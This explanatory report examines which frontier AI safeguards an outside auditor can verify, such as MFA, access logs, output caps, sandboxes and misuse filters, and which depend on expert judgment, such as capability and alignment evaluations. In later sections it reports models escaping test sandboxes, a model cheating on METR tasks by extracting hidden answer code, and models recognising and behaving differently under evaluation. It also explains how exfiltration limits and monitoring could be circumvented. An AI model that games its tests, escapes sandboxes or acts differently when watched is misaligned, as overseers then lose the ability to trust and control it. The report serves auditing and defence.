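# Which frontier AI safeguards an outside auditor can verify, and how much those safeguards protect

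## What auditors do and what frontier AI safeguards are

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure they use to prevent serious harm from their models, including harm that results if the models are stolen. In an audit, an independent outsider checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Audits of AI safeguards are new, unlike financial audits, which are routine. In September 2026, executives of six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

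There is no agreed definition of the frontier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if its performance across a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. They use capability rather than computing power or spending because it bears more directly on risk. They define a developer as a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do, which excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model.

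Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had one as of May 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, these frameworks usually have two stages. First, the company tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, the company adds protections and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

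### The main families of safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A thief who runs stolen weights bypasses every protection the developer built into its public service. Measures to secure weights include access controls on servers, multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity besides the password), logs of who opened which file, and physical control of data centres.

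Developers limit misuse inside that service by training the model to refuse certain requests and by running classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, on its inputs and outputs. They can also cap the number of requests from one account or reserve a less restricted version for selected customers.

Evaluations test the model itself. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, staff give the model questions and tasks to find out whether it could help someone break into a company's network or build a biological weapon. In an alignment evaluation, they look for behavior nobody asked for, such as lying or acting outside the assigned task. Both depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do, because a model may fail a task with a careless prompt and succeed with a good one. An evaluation protects people only if someone acts on the result, by adding a safeguard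 or holding the model back.

Monitoring begins once people, including the developer's own staff, are using the model. Software and human reviewers check requests and outputs for signs of abuse or odd behaviour, and an incident team responds to what they find. In a release decision, someone with authority uses the evidence available from all of this to choose whether to publish a model, restrict it or postpone it.

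These families of safeguards depend on one another, so it is hard to rate any of them alone. Brundage and colleagues describe a company whose public service is well engineered, with authentication and abuse monitoring, but whose stored model weights are comparatively exposed. An auditor who examined only the service could give it an accurate, favourable report and still miss the weakness that determines the company's overall risk.

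### How an auditor gathers evidence

Auditors of financial controls have a settled vocabulary for evidence, and most of it also applies to AI safeguards. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of publicly traded companies and sets the rules they follow. Its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are enquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance.

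Enquiry means asking knowledgeable people. Auditors do this throughout an audit, but it is never enough by itself to conclude that a control works. Observation means watching someone carry out a procedure. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, warns that observation provides evidence only about the moment of watching, and that people may behave differently when an auditor is watching. Inspection means examining records, or physically examining an asset. The reliability of records depends on where they came from, so auditors must test whether company-produced information is accurate and complete, and they trust originals more than copies. In re-performance, the auditor independently repeats a test or control that company staff originally carried out, to see whether the result is the same.

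Applied to two safeguards, one from weight security and one from evaluation, the four procedures might run like this:

| Procedure | Multi-factor authentication on weight storage | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | Ask the administrator which accounts need a second proof of identity | Ask the team how it prompted the model |
| Observation | Watch an engineer log in | Watch the team run a batch of tests |
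| Inspection | Read the settings and the login records | Read the questions, transcripts and scores |
| Re-performance | Try to log in with a password alone | Run the same tests on the same model |

At the end of the middle column, the auditor knows whether the authentication works. Any competent colleague with the same access would very probably agree. Authentication is therefore a checkable safeguard, meaning that two competent auditors could reach the same conclusion about its presence and operation from records, settings or inspection. The right-hand column ends with the auditor holding a score that matches the company's, but still not knowing whether the tests were any good. The evaluation is a judgment-based safeguard, meaning that nobody can settle whether it is adequate without expert opinion, even with every record.

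Re-performance is also harder for an evaluation than the table suggests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a tester who wants to replicate one may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Even then, the answers vary because frontier models do not respond identically each time. Replication does catch problems such as mistakes in the original testing or results that change substantially with small changes in wording. But checking whether a test measures the right thing requires a review of its method by people who know both evaluation and the hazard in question.

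The accounting rules already allow for some of this difference. The PCAOB asks for more evidence when a control carries more risk, and it lists the control's complexity and the significance of the judgments involved among the factors that raise that risk. It generally rates automated controls as lower risk if the general controls over the company's computer systems are effective. It also accepts that some controls, such as management's philosophy and operating style, may leave no documents. Frontier developers have similar controls. For example, an auditor would have to rely mainly on interviews to learn whether safety researchers feel free to object to a launch.

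### Design, operation and degrees of assurance

A control can fail in its design or in its operation, and auditors test for both. The PCAOB defines a control's design as effective if the control would meet its objective when operated as prescribed by competent people with the necessary authority. A control's operation is effective if it worked as designed throughout the period the audit covers. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every copy of its weights. If one employee can approve twice from two accounts, the design is flawed even if everyone follows it. If the design is sound but staff let a dozen copies through without proper approval in a busy week, the control failed in operation. An auditor can often find the design flaw by reading the policy and walking through one approval. Finding the operating failure requires records from the whole period, and testing a longer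 span gives stronger evidence.

Under PCAOB standards, financial auditors can judge a control effective even if it sometimes deviates from its design, because internal control never gives absolute assurance. That tolerance suits errors that are small or can be corrected later. It is poorly suited to protecting model weights, because a single unapproved copy may be a theft, and nobody can recall a stolen file.

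Auditors also offer different levels of assurance. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, distinguishes two. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives an opinion, such as that the company complied with its policy in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion, and reports only whether they noticed anything that suggests a material misstatement.

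The difference in wording is easy to miss. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a limited engagement on an AI system: over three weeks, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A hurried reader may take that as a finding that the system cannot. It tells the reader only that one team, with three weeks and the access it had, did not see it happen. At this level auditors take the company's own statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call such work an audit. (They propose four graded levels for frontier AI, of which this is the lowest.)

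### Carrying out a step and reducing a risk

Assurance of either degree applies only to a particular criterion, and a company can meet a criterion without making anyone safer. Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of review that an outsider might do. A compliance review checks whether the company is following its safety framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, is enough to deal with the risk.

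A developer's framework might require a biological-weapons evaluation before every release. The team runs the evaluation a week before launch, files the report, and has a vice-president sign it. But the team asks each question only once, gives the model no tools, and tests general microbiology but not the practical steps that experts regard as the real obstacle to making a weapon. The model scores low, and the developer releases it. This is procedural compliance, meaning that the company carried out the steps its policy lists, whether or not they reduced the risk. An auditor who inspected the file would find the right documents with the right dates, and could honestly give reasonable assurance that the evaluation took place as the framework required.

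A bare record of testing can convey little, even when nobody hides anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, recently examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. The two had agreed on five business days, but SecureBio got four, NPR reported from SecureBio's own disclosure. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that at least twenty are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. A checklist item for "independent biology evaluation before release" would be accurately ticked, but the tick would not show how short or narrow the evaluation was.

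### Why lawmakers care about checkability

Regulators could not evenly enforce a law requiring good evaluations instead of paperwork if nobody could verify whether companies complied. If a statute ordered every developer to test its models "adequately", two inspectors could read the same file and disagree, so that one company paid a fine and a rival with the same practice did not. A careful developer might spend months on its tests while a careless one made the same claim for far less money, and regulators could not tell them apart. Lawmakers can avoid this by writing duties that any competent inspector would assess alike, which in practice favours checkable safeguards.

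Illinois's audit law requires an audit, but an auditor needs something definite to audit against. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive standards in existing regulation at the start of 2026. Companies generally had to have some safety policy, and in some places it did not need to be detailed. The companies' own frameworks are not always precise either. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which no conduct could breach. They would replace such clauses with ones that specify when the company must consult an expert. Otherwise, they warn, a review can become box-ticking against commitments so vague that they cover almost any behaviour.

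According to Brundage and colleagues, rigid audit standards can turn into box-ticking that misses real risks, while loose ones let companies choose auditors likely to give a favourable opinion and let auditors cut corners. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure and lose sight of what it stood for. In an audit, this means a company meets the letter of its listed requirements but neglects the risk behind them. Frontier AI standards can also fall out of date, since standards usually take years to revise and models change within months.

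### Two claims inside one worry

A general worry about auditing AI companies combines two separate claims, that audits will focus on what is easy to check and that this will leave everyone less safe.

The protection claim is that checkable safeguards have less protective value than judgment-based ones. A safeguard's protective value is how much it lowers the chance or size of the harm it is meant to prevent. Testing this claim requires evidence of how many thefts or attacks a given control stops, and how much a good evaluation changes what a company does.

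Displacement is the movement of effort from safeguards that auditors do not examine to those they do. The displacement claim is that auditing checkable safeguards draws effort away from the measures that protect most. Testing it requires evidence on how companies allocate staff, money and attention with and without audits. Homewood and colleagues note that a review diverts employees' and managers' time, and they cite research in which employees improved their performance when they expected an audit. Neither point establishes displacement, because the improvement could come from extra effort or from effort taken from other work. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily, and often without meaning to, examine the things that are simplest to read and pass over the ones that carry the most risk. Their warning is about where auditors look, and displacement also requires companies to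 rearrange their work to match.

Checkable safeguards might protect less than others without audits doing any harm. For example, multi-factor authentication might do less to prevent a catastrophe than a first-rate evaluation, but auditing it might take only a few days from a security team that would never have run evaluations. Audits could also do harm even if checkable safeguards protect as well as the rest on average, because preparing for them might pull the company's few experts off the one evaluation that mattered. If checkable safeguards protect more than the work they crowd out, an audit that moves effort towards them makes the company safer.

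## Safeguards that can be verified from records, settings or inspection

An auditor can check a safeguard against a description only if the description is concrete, and most of the concrete descriptions for frontier AI come from two documents. One is a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies and set out what it would take to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. The other is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission released the Code as a voluntary tool on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

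RAND defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop, and for each level it lists the measures that it and its experts estimated to be the minimum. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. SL2 covers professional hackers looking for easy targets, SL3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and SL4 covers the routine operations of leading state hacking groups. SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a standard for that level.

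Under the European Commission's Code, each developer defines its own Security Goal, meaning the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal has to cover insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. For each objective, the Code lists measures that achieve it. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change to the Commission's AI Office. Deciding whether the substitute is equally good takes an expert, so replacing a listed measure can turn a safeguard that an auditor could check directly into one that requires judgment.

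### Multi-factor authentication

At SL1, RAND expects a second factor on every account with sensitive access, usually a text message or an authenticator app. At SL2, anyone who works directly with the weights must use a physical security key for every action or whenever about a minute has passed since the last use. Signatories of the European Commission's Code commit to multi-factor authentication on their networks and for access to unreleased weights, and to checking who has that access at least every six months.

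The auditor asks for the login policy, exported directly from the system that enforces it, along with a full list of accounts and a list of any accounts exempt from the policy. The auditor tries to log in with a password alone. Where the policy requires a physical key, the auditor also tries a text-message code. Both attempts should fail. The auditor needs to test more than one ordinary account, because settings can differ between staff, contractors and the automated accounts that programs use to reach each other.

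If every attempt to log in without the second factor fails, the policy was in force that day for the kinds of account tested, and login records can extend the finding over the audited period. Some accounts are exempt. Many companies keep an emergency account that works when the login system breaks down, and automated accounts are exempt because a program cannot press a physical key. An auditor can easily count these accounts, but the danger depends on what each one can reach. Determined attackers also get round the second factor. RAND cites a press report that the hackers behind the SolarWinds breach, which compromised many organisations through one software supplier, did this with the same trick as a criminal group called Lapsus$. The second factor also does not stop a thief who steals a session that is already logged in.

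### Access lists and logs

RAND's SL1 includes a basic log of which account opened the weights and when. At SL2, the company keeps this log in a system that lets staff add entries but not edit them. At SL3, no more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, no more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may copy them. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

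An auditor can check in minutes whether the number of names on an access list is within the limit, but checking that the list is complete takes longer. The auditor takes the permissions directly from the storage system and compares them with personnel records to find people who have left. Signatories of the European Commission's Code keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, so the auditor can also search the network for copies missing from the registry. To test the log, the auditor asks an engineer to open a weight file at a known time, looks for the entry, and then asks an administrator to try to delete that entry.

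A pass shows that the permissions match the approved list and that the log captures access and resists tampering, but not that anyone reads the log. At SL3, RAND adds regular manual review, automated alerts and decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that no employee uses. Many experts think decoys are ineffective against intruders, but they would work well for an auditor, who could test whether the company monitors its logs by opening a decoy unannounced and checking whether anyone has reacted by the next day.

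Someone who reads access logs carefully may still see only an authorised engineer doing ordinary work. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases of employees convicted of taking data. Much of what colleagues notice would never appear in an access log.

### Limits on outbound data

Frontier models are large files, so capping how much data can leave a server slows their theft. As one option at SL3, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code in a secure environment, provided total output stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year. Its example is a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or about 0.35% of a one-terabyte model.

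The auditor asks for the cap setting and traffic records from the device that carries outbound traffic, then tries to send out a dummy file larger than the cap. The test is worth repeating with the file split among several accounts, because a cap on each account protects less than a cap on the total. At SL4, RAND moves the cap into hardware, which makes it harder for an intruder who controls the software to lift it.

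If the transfer stops where it should, the cap works on that route. Whether the cap is low enough is mostly a matter of arithmetic. RAND also describes an allowance of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. A thief would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model through one account, but only 20 months through all 50. RAND warns that a thief may not need the whole file. A copy compressed to four bits per weight can still perform decently, and even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, a thief could remove it through the 50 accounts within two months. Confirming that each researcher has a one-gigabyte cap does not show that the model is protected.

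Some tools also bypass the cap. RAND notes that much existing software for debugging models and studying their internals gives users full access to the weights, so an auditor should ask which tools researchers actually use. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output caps in general. Some considered them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate work. The European Commission's Code mentions output caps as one method of hardening access but sets no figure, so auditors working from the Code alone could confirm that a cap exists and still disagree about whether it is tight enough.

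### Isolation of test environments

Developers test models in sandboxes, closed computing environments where a model can run code without access to anything outside. The European Commission's Code lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines, as the measure against a model copying itself out of the company's control. An auditor can check the network rules, the list of software and accounts inside the sandbox, and the record of which sandbox version each test used.

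After reading these, the auditor tries, from inside the sandbox, to open an outside web address, look up a domain name, download a software package and reach the next machine on the network. Every attempt should fail. A further check can show whether the company uses the same sandbox the auditor saw. At SL3, RAND wants a read-only master copy of security-relevant software (a gold image) and frequent comparisons between it and the running software. A mismatch may indicate a breach or only a mistake, but RAND considers it critical to correct either one. An auditor could use the same comparison to find out whether last month's evaluations ran in the approved configuration.

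A pass proves only that the routes the auditors thought to try were closed in that environment at that time. Engineers may build a new sandbox for each evaluation, and they can forget to close a connection they opened to install a package. In 2026 some models got out of test environments that their developers had believed were closed. A capable model might also escape through an undiscovered flaw in the sandbox software, even if every setting was correct.

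### Release sign-offs

Signatories of the European Commission's Code give the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time they put it on the market. The report includes a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators' input informed the decision. Signatories also keep track of the key decisions in their risk management so they can show them to the AI Office on request. To protect the weights, RAND expects at SL3 that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each authorised copy of the full weights. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the approval of code changes, for example with a command that forces a change through.

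To check that every release was approved, the auditor should start from deployment records, because the approvals folder covers only releases that had an approval. The auditor lists every version that went live during the period and looks for an approval of each, dated before the launch and naming the exact version that customers received. They can also ask an engineer to try to deploy a harmless test version without approval, which the system should block.

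A clean result shows that someone with the required authority approved each version before its release, but not whether that person read the evaluation results, understood them or felt free to refuse. Small changes may also escape the process, because a developer can alter a model's behaviour with more training or new standing instructions without calling it a release. The Code requires developers to update their report before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines the original justification. An auditor can check the dates, but someone has to judge whether a change was serious enough to require an update.

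### Whether a misuse filter is on

Evaluators working under the European Commission's Code have to consider whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated a developer's safety measures. For a filter that screens requests and answers, the auditor asks for the deployment settings, the number of requests the model answered and the number the filter scored over the same period. If the model answered ten million requests and the filter scored nine million, one million requests bypassed the filter.

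Then the auditor sends a harmless phrase that the developer has set the filter to block. They send it by every route customers use to reach the model, including the chat application, the API, cloud resellers and versions that customers have fine-tuned. RAND advises that, at SL3, sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that skips the monitoring, so a single route that lets the phrase through is a failure.

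If the filter catches the test phrase everywhere, it was on. This test fits one kind of external check in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), determining whether a safeguard functions as intended. The Forum treats adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to defeat the safeguard, as a separate exercise. Experts need to assess how well the filter resists cleverly worded dangerous requests and how sensitive it is. A filter can be on but set so loosely that it blocks little besides the test phrase.

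Filters are also easy to change after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, withdraw the finding when an assumption no longer holds, and use software to monitor fast-changing settings between full audits. This is realistic for the safeguards in this group, since a program can check a setting every hour, but much harder for safeguards that depend on staff remembering an instruction. RAND recommends enforcing policies in code wherever feasible. As an example of what can happen when policies rely on people, it cites the millions of emails that people sent to Mali's .ml addresses instead of the US military's .mil addresses.

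### What sixty clean access grants show

An auditor can read a setting directly, but there may be thousands of separate approvals to check, so auditors usually test a sample. Even a company that gives only 100 people access to its weights can accumulate many approvals if it follows RAND's recommendation that permissions expire and need renewal.

Suppose the list contains 2,000 grants from the past year. The auditor draws 60 at random and checks that the right person approved each one before access began. All 60 are in order. If a share *p* of all grants is improper, the chance that a random grant is proper is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 60 are proper is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 60 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

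(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

The calculation assumes a large population, as auditors' printed tables do. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from an audit guide by the American accountants' professional body, gives an upper bound of 2.4% for a sample of 125 with no exceptions, and 1.0% for one of 300. One exception in the sample of 125 raises the bound to 3.8%.

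The bound means that if more than 4.9% of the grants were improper, a sample of 60 would contain no improper grants less than one time in twenty. It is not an estimate of how many grants are improper. Among 2,000 grants, the bound allows for up to 97 improper ones. If 20 were improper (1%), the auditor would still have a better than even chance of finding none in a sample of 60.

Even this modest conclusion depends on how the auditor drew and tested the sample. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection. A grant that an administrator made by editing permissions directly may be missing from the list, and then it cannot be selected. The board also requires auditors to count an item they cannot test as an exception, so a grant with lost paperwork counts against the result. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the evaluation of a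 sample covers only whether exceptions are likely to appear in it in proportion to their frequency in the population, not whether the auditor recognizes them. An auditor who accepts a forged approval would therefore arrive at the same 4.9%.

Auditors in other fields routinely accept bounds like this. The US housing department's audit guide, HUD (2011), allows exception rates of 5% to 10% and requires 48 clean items for the 5% rate or 23 for the 10% rate, at 90% confidence. Linford & Co, a firm that audits the controls of service companies, uses tables that aim for at least 90% confidence. These rates, like the occasional deviations that financial auditors tolerate, are poorly suited to servers that hold model weights, because one improper grant of access may be enough for a theft.

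Sampling that finds random errors can easily miss a capable attacker. If one of the 2,000 grants is a thief's, a sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including it. The auditor would need to check 1,900 grants to have a 95% chance. Checking all 2,000 would remove the sampling problem, and software can often do this when the approvals are electronic. A larger problem would remain, because an attacker who steals an engineer's login or recruits the engineer uses a grant whose paperwork is in order. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 addresses, but also calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

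Other attackers don't need to be granted access. The breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. No sample of access grants would have included that computer. RAND expects capable attackers to have several unreported software flaws at a time, and access records are irrelevant to those.

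### Using the lists as checklists

RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. It also cautions that an overly prescriptive framework may divert attention from an organisation's specific needs to a predefined set of requirements. This is close to the displacement claim, but RAND presents it as a risk and gives no evidence of how often it happens. A later RAND report draws on case studies of regimes that enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors, so RAND does not consider formal compliance useless.

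The 2024 list is still useful for finding weaknesses. RAND suggests comparing a company with a benchmark to see whether it consistently falls short of what experts expect, so repeated failures are more informative than repeated passes. Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another, because attackers can take separate routes to the same weights. A company with otherwise comprehensive security can still have its model stolen through one forgotten, less secure copy. RAND also found that its experts agreed more about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which ones protect the most. An auditor who reports that a company passed 45 of 50 items therefore has no agreed way to say how much the other five matter.

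For the six safeguards here, the evidence and its limits compare as follows.

| Safeguard | Evidence | What a pass proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Exported login policy, account and exemption lists, failed password-only login | The policy was in force for the account types tested | What exempt accounts can reach; whether a thief can steal a live session |
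| Access lists and logs | Permissions from the storage system, registry of copies, log entry from a test access | Permissions match the approved list, and the log captures access | Whether anyone reads the log; whether an authorised person is a thief |
| Outbound data limits | Cap setting, traffic records, blocked dummy transfer | The cap works on the route tested | Whether the cap is low enough; whether other routes exist |
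| Sandbox isolation | Network rules, version records, failed attempts to get out | The routes tried were closed at that time | Untried routes, later changes, undiscovered software flaws |
| Release sign-offs | Deployment records matched to dated approvals of the same version | An authorised person approved each version before launch | Whether that person understood the evidence or could refuse |
| Misuse filter is on | Deployment settings, matching request counts, blocked test phrase | The filter was running on every route tested | How well it resists a skilled user; whether someone has changed it since |

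## Safeguards whose adequacy rests on expert judgment

An auditor with complete records can know exactly how a developer tested a model and still not know whether the model is dangerous. Checkable safeguards also leave some questions open, such as whether anyone reads the access log. But for evaluations, the strength of misuse filters, monitoring and safety culture, the open questions matter most.

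### The steps of a capability evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a small criminal group break into a hospital's network. Staff choose the threat to test for, pick tasks that stand in for it, elicit the model's best performance on those tasks, and score the results. They then infer from the scores how much the model would help real criminals. An auditor can use records to verify part of every step.

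| Step | What an auditor can confirm from logs and files | What needs an expert's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of threat | Staff named an attacker and a harm before testing began | Whether that attacker is the one to worry about |
| Tasks | Which tasks ran, in which version, and which ones staff dropped | Whether the tasks resemble the real harm, and whether correct answers pass |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, time and number of attempts | Whether a better effort would have got more out of the model |
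| Scoring | Every transcript and score, and whether the totals add up | What counts as a success when the model cheats or half succeeds |
| Inference to real risk | Whether the report quotes the scores correctly | Whether the scores justify the conclusion |

The threat a developer chooses to test for can determine the result. A model that explains basic hacking techniques gives experienced hackers little help but may help novices a lot, so it can look harmless or alarming depending on which group the developer considers. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies and evaluators typically don't publish substantive threat models, which are detailed accounts of who would cause the harm and how. Outside experts can therefore rarely object that a developer tested for the wrong attacker.

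An auditor can check which prompts were used to elicit a model's abilities, but the logs can't establish whether untried prompts would have worked better. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of prompts can matter when testing whether language models can tell a transcript of an evaluation from a transcript of ordinary use. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An earlier benchmark had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance and cost on a single model. When Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, scores rose by as much as 0.08, though for one model, GPT-5.4, the old questions did about as well. An auditor could have confirmed that every model in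 the earlier benchmark received the same prompts, but that practice understated some models' ability.

### Flawed tasks in a well-documented benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. The model receives a description of a fault and the surrounding code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it is not shown. Almost everything an auditor might request is public, including the problems, the tests and the original human repairs. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 older problems, with three reviewing each one independently. OpenAI also used the set for safety, because it tracks such coding ability as part of its safety framework.

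In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI staff had picked out 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138, about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix and rejected other fixes that worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. One test required a function with a specific name that was not in the description, so an engineer who solved the problem but chose another name would have failed.

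The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the 500, and the rest may contain flaws that nobody looked for. An audit of failures is good at finding tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient are more likely to be among the problems models passed, where they make a model look more capable than it is.

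OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some of the problems, so each had seen some of them in training. The scores accurately recorded the test results, but they increasingly reflected the models' exposure to the answers.

The company recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. Reviewers who could all read the same tasks reached different totals. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the same flagged tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The company estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, a narrower category because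 a task can also be broken by being too easy to pass.

Programming is probably one of the easier fields for this kind of audit. Qualified engineers are plentiful, and they can run a disputed fix to see whether it works. Reviewers can't build a weapon to settle a dispute about a bioweapons test, so they have to rely more on opinion, and fewer people are qualified to give one.

### Three results from the same runs

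METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

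METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The scoring rule can change a model's measured horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a hypothetical model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter than these tasks. If the evaluator counts cheating as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the evaluator discards the cheated attempts, the rate is 4 of 7, or 57%. The scoring of a few ambiguous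 attempts on the longest tasks can therefore change the horizon substantially.

There are arguments for each rule. A model that cheats has not shown it can do the work, so an accurate estimate of its skill should leave the attempt out or count it as a failure. But finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is itself a dangerous skill. METR thinks that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the scoring problem is partly an elicitation problem.

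Any competent auditor who accepted METR's list of cheating attempts could have applied METR's standing rule and arrived at 11.3 hours. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

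### A sound conclusion with weak support

Even good scores do not measure how much risk a model adds, so the developer has to make an argument about that risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May with access to non-public material.

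METR found one error that anyone with the survey forms could have caught. Anthropic had asked staff how they used the model, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's other objections were matters of judgment. It thought the survey was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and it said Anthropic's report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model could not do research and development in key domains.

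The report would have passed an audit that checked only whether Anthropic's conclusion was right, but it would have failed one that checked whether the evidence supported that conclusion. The second kind of audit is better because a company that reasons badly can be right about one model by luck and wrong about the next.

### Alignment evaluations and models that recognise a test

For an alignment evaluation, staff might give the model an impossible programming task and check whether it falsely claims success. The transcript fully records the model's actions, but experts still have to judge whether the situation was convincing, whether the conduct was misaligned or merely mistaken, and whether the model would do the same in real use. Developers rely on such tests and sometimes postpone a release because of them.

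*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, points out that safety benchmarks rely on the unstated assumption that a model's behaviour under test reliably indicates its behaviour in deployment. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, threatens that assumption. It can bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it thinks it is being graded, or misbehave because it thinks the situation is a simulation without consequences.

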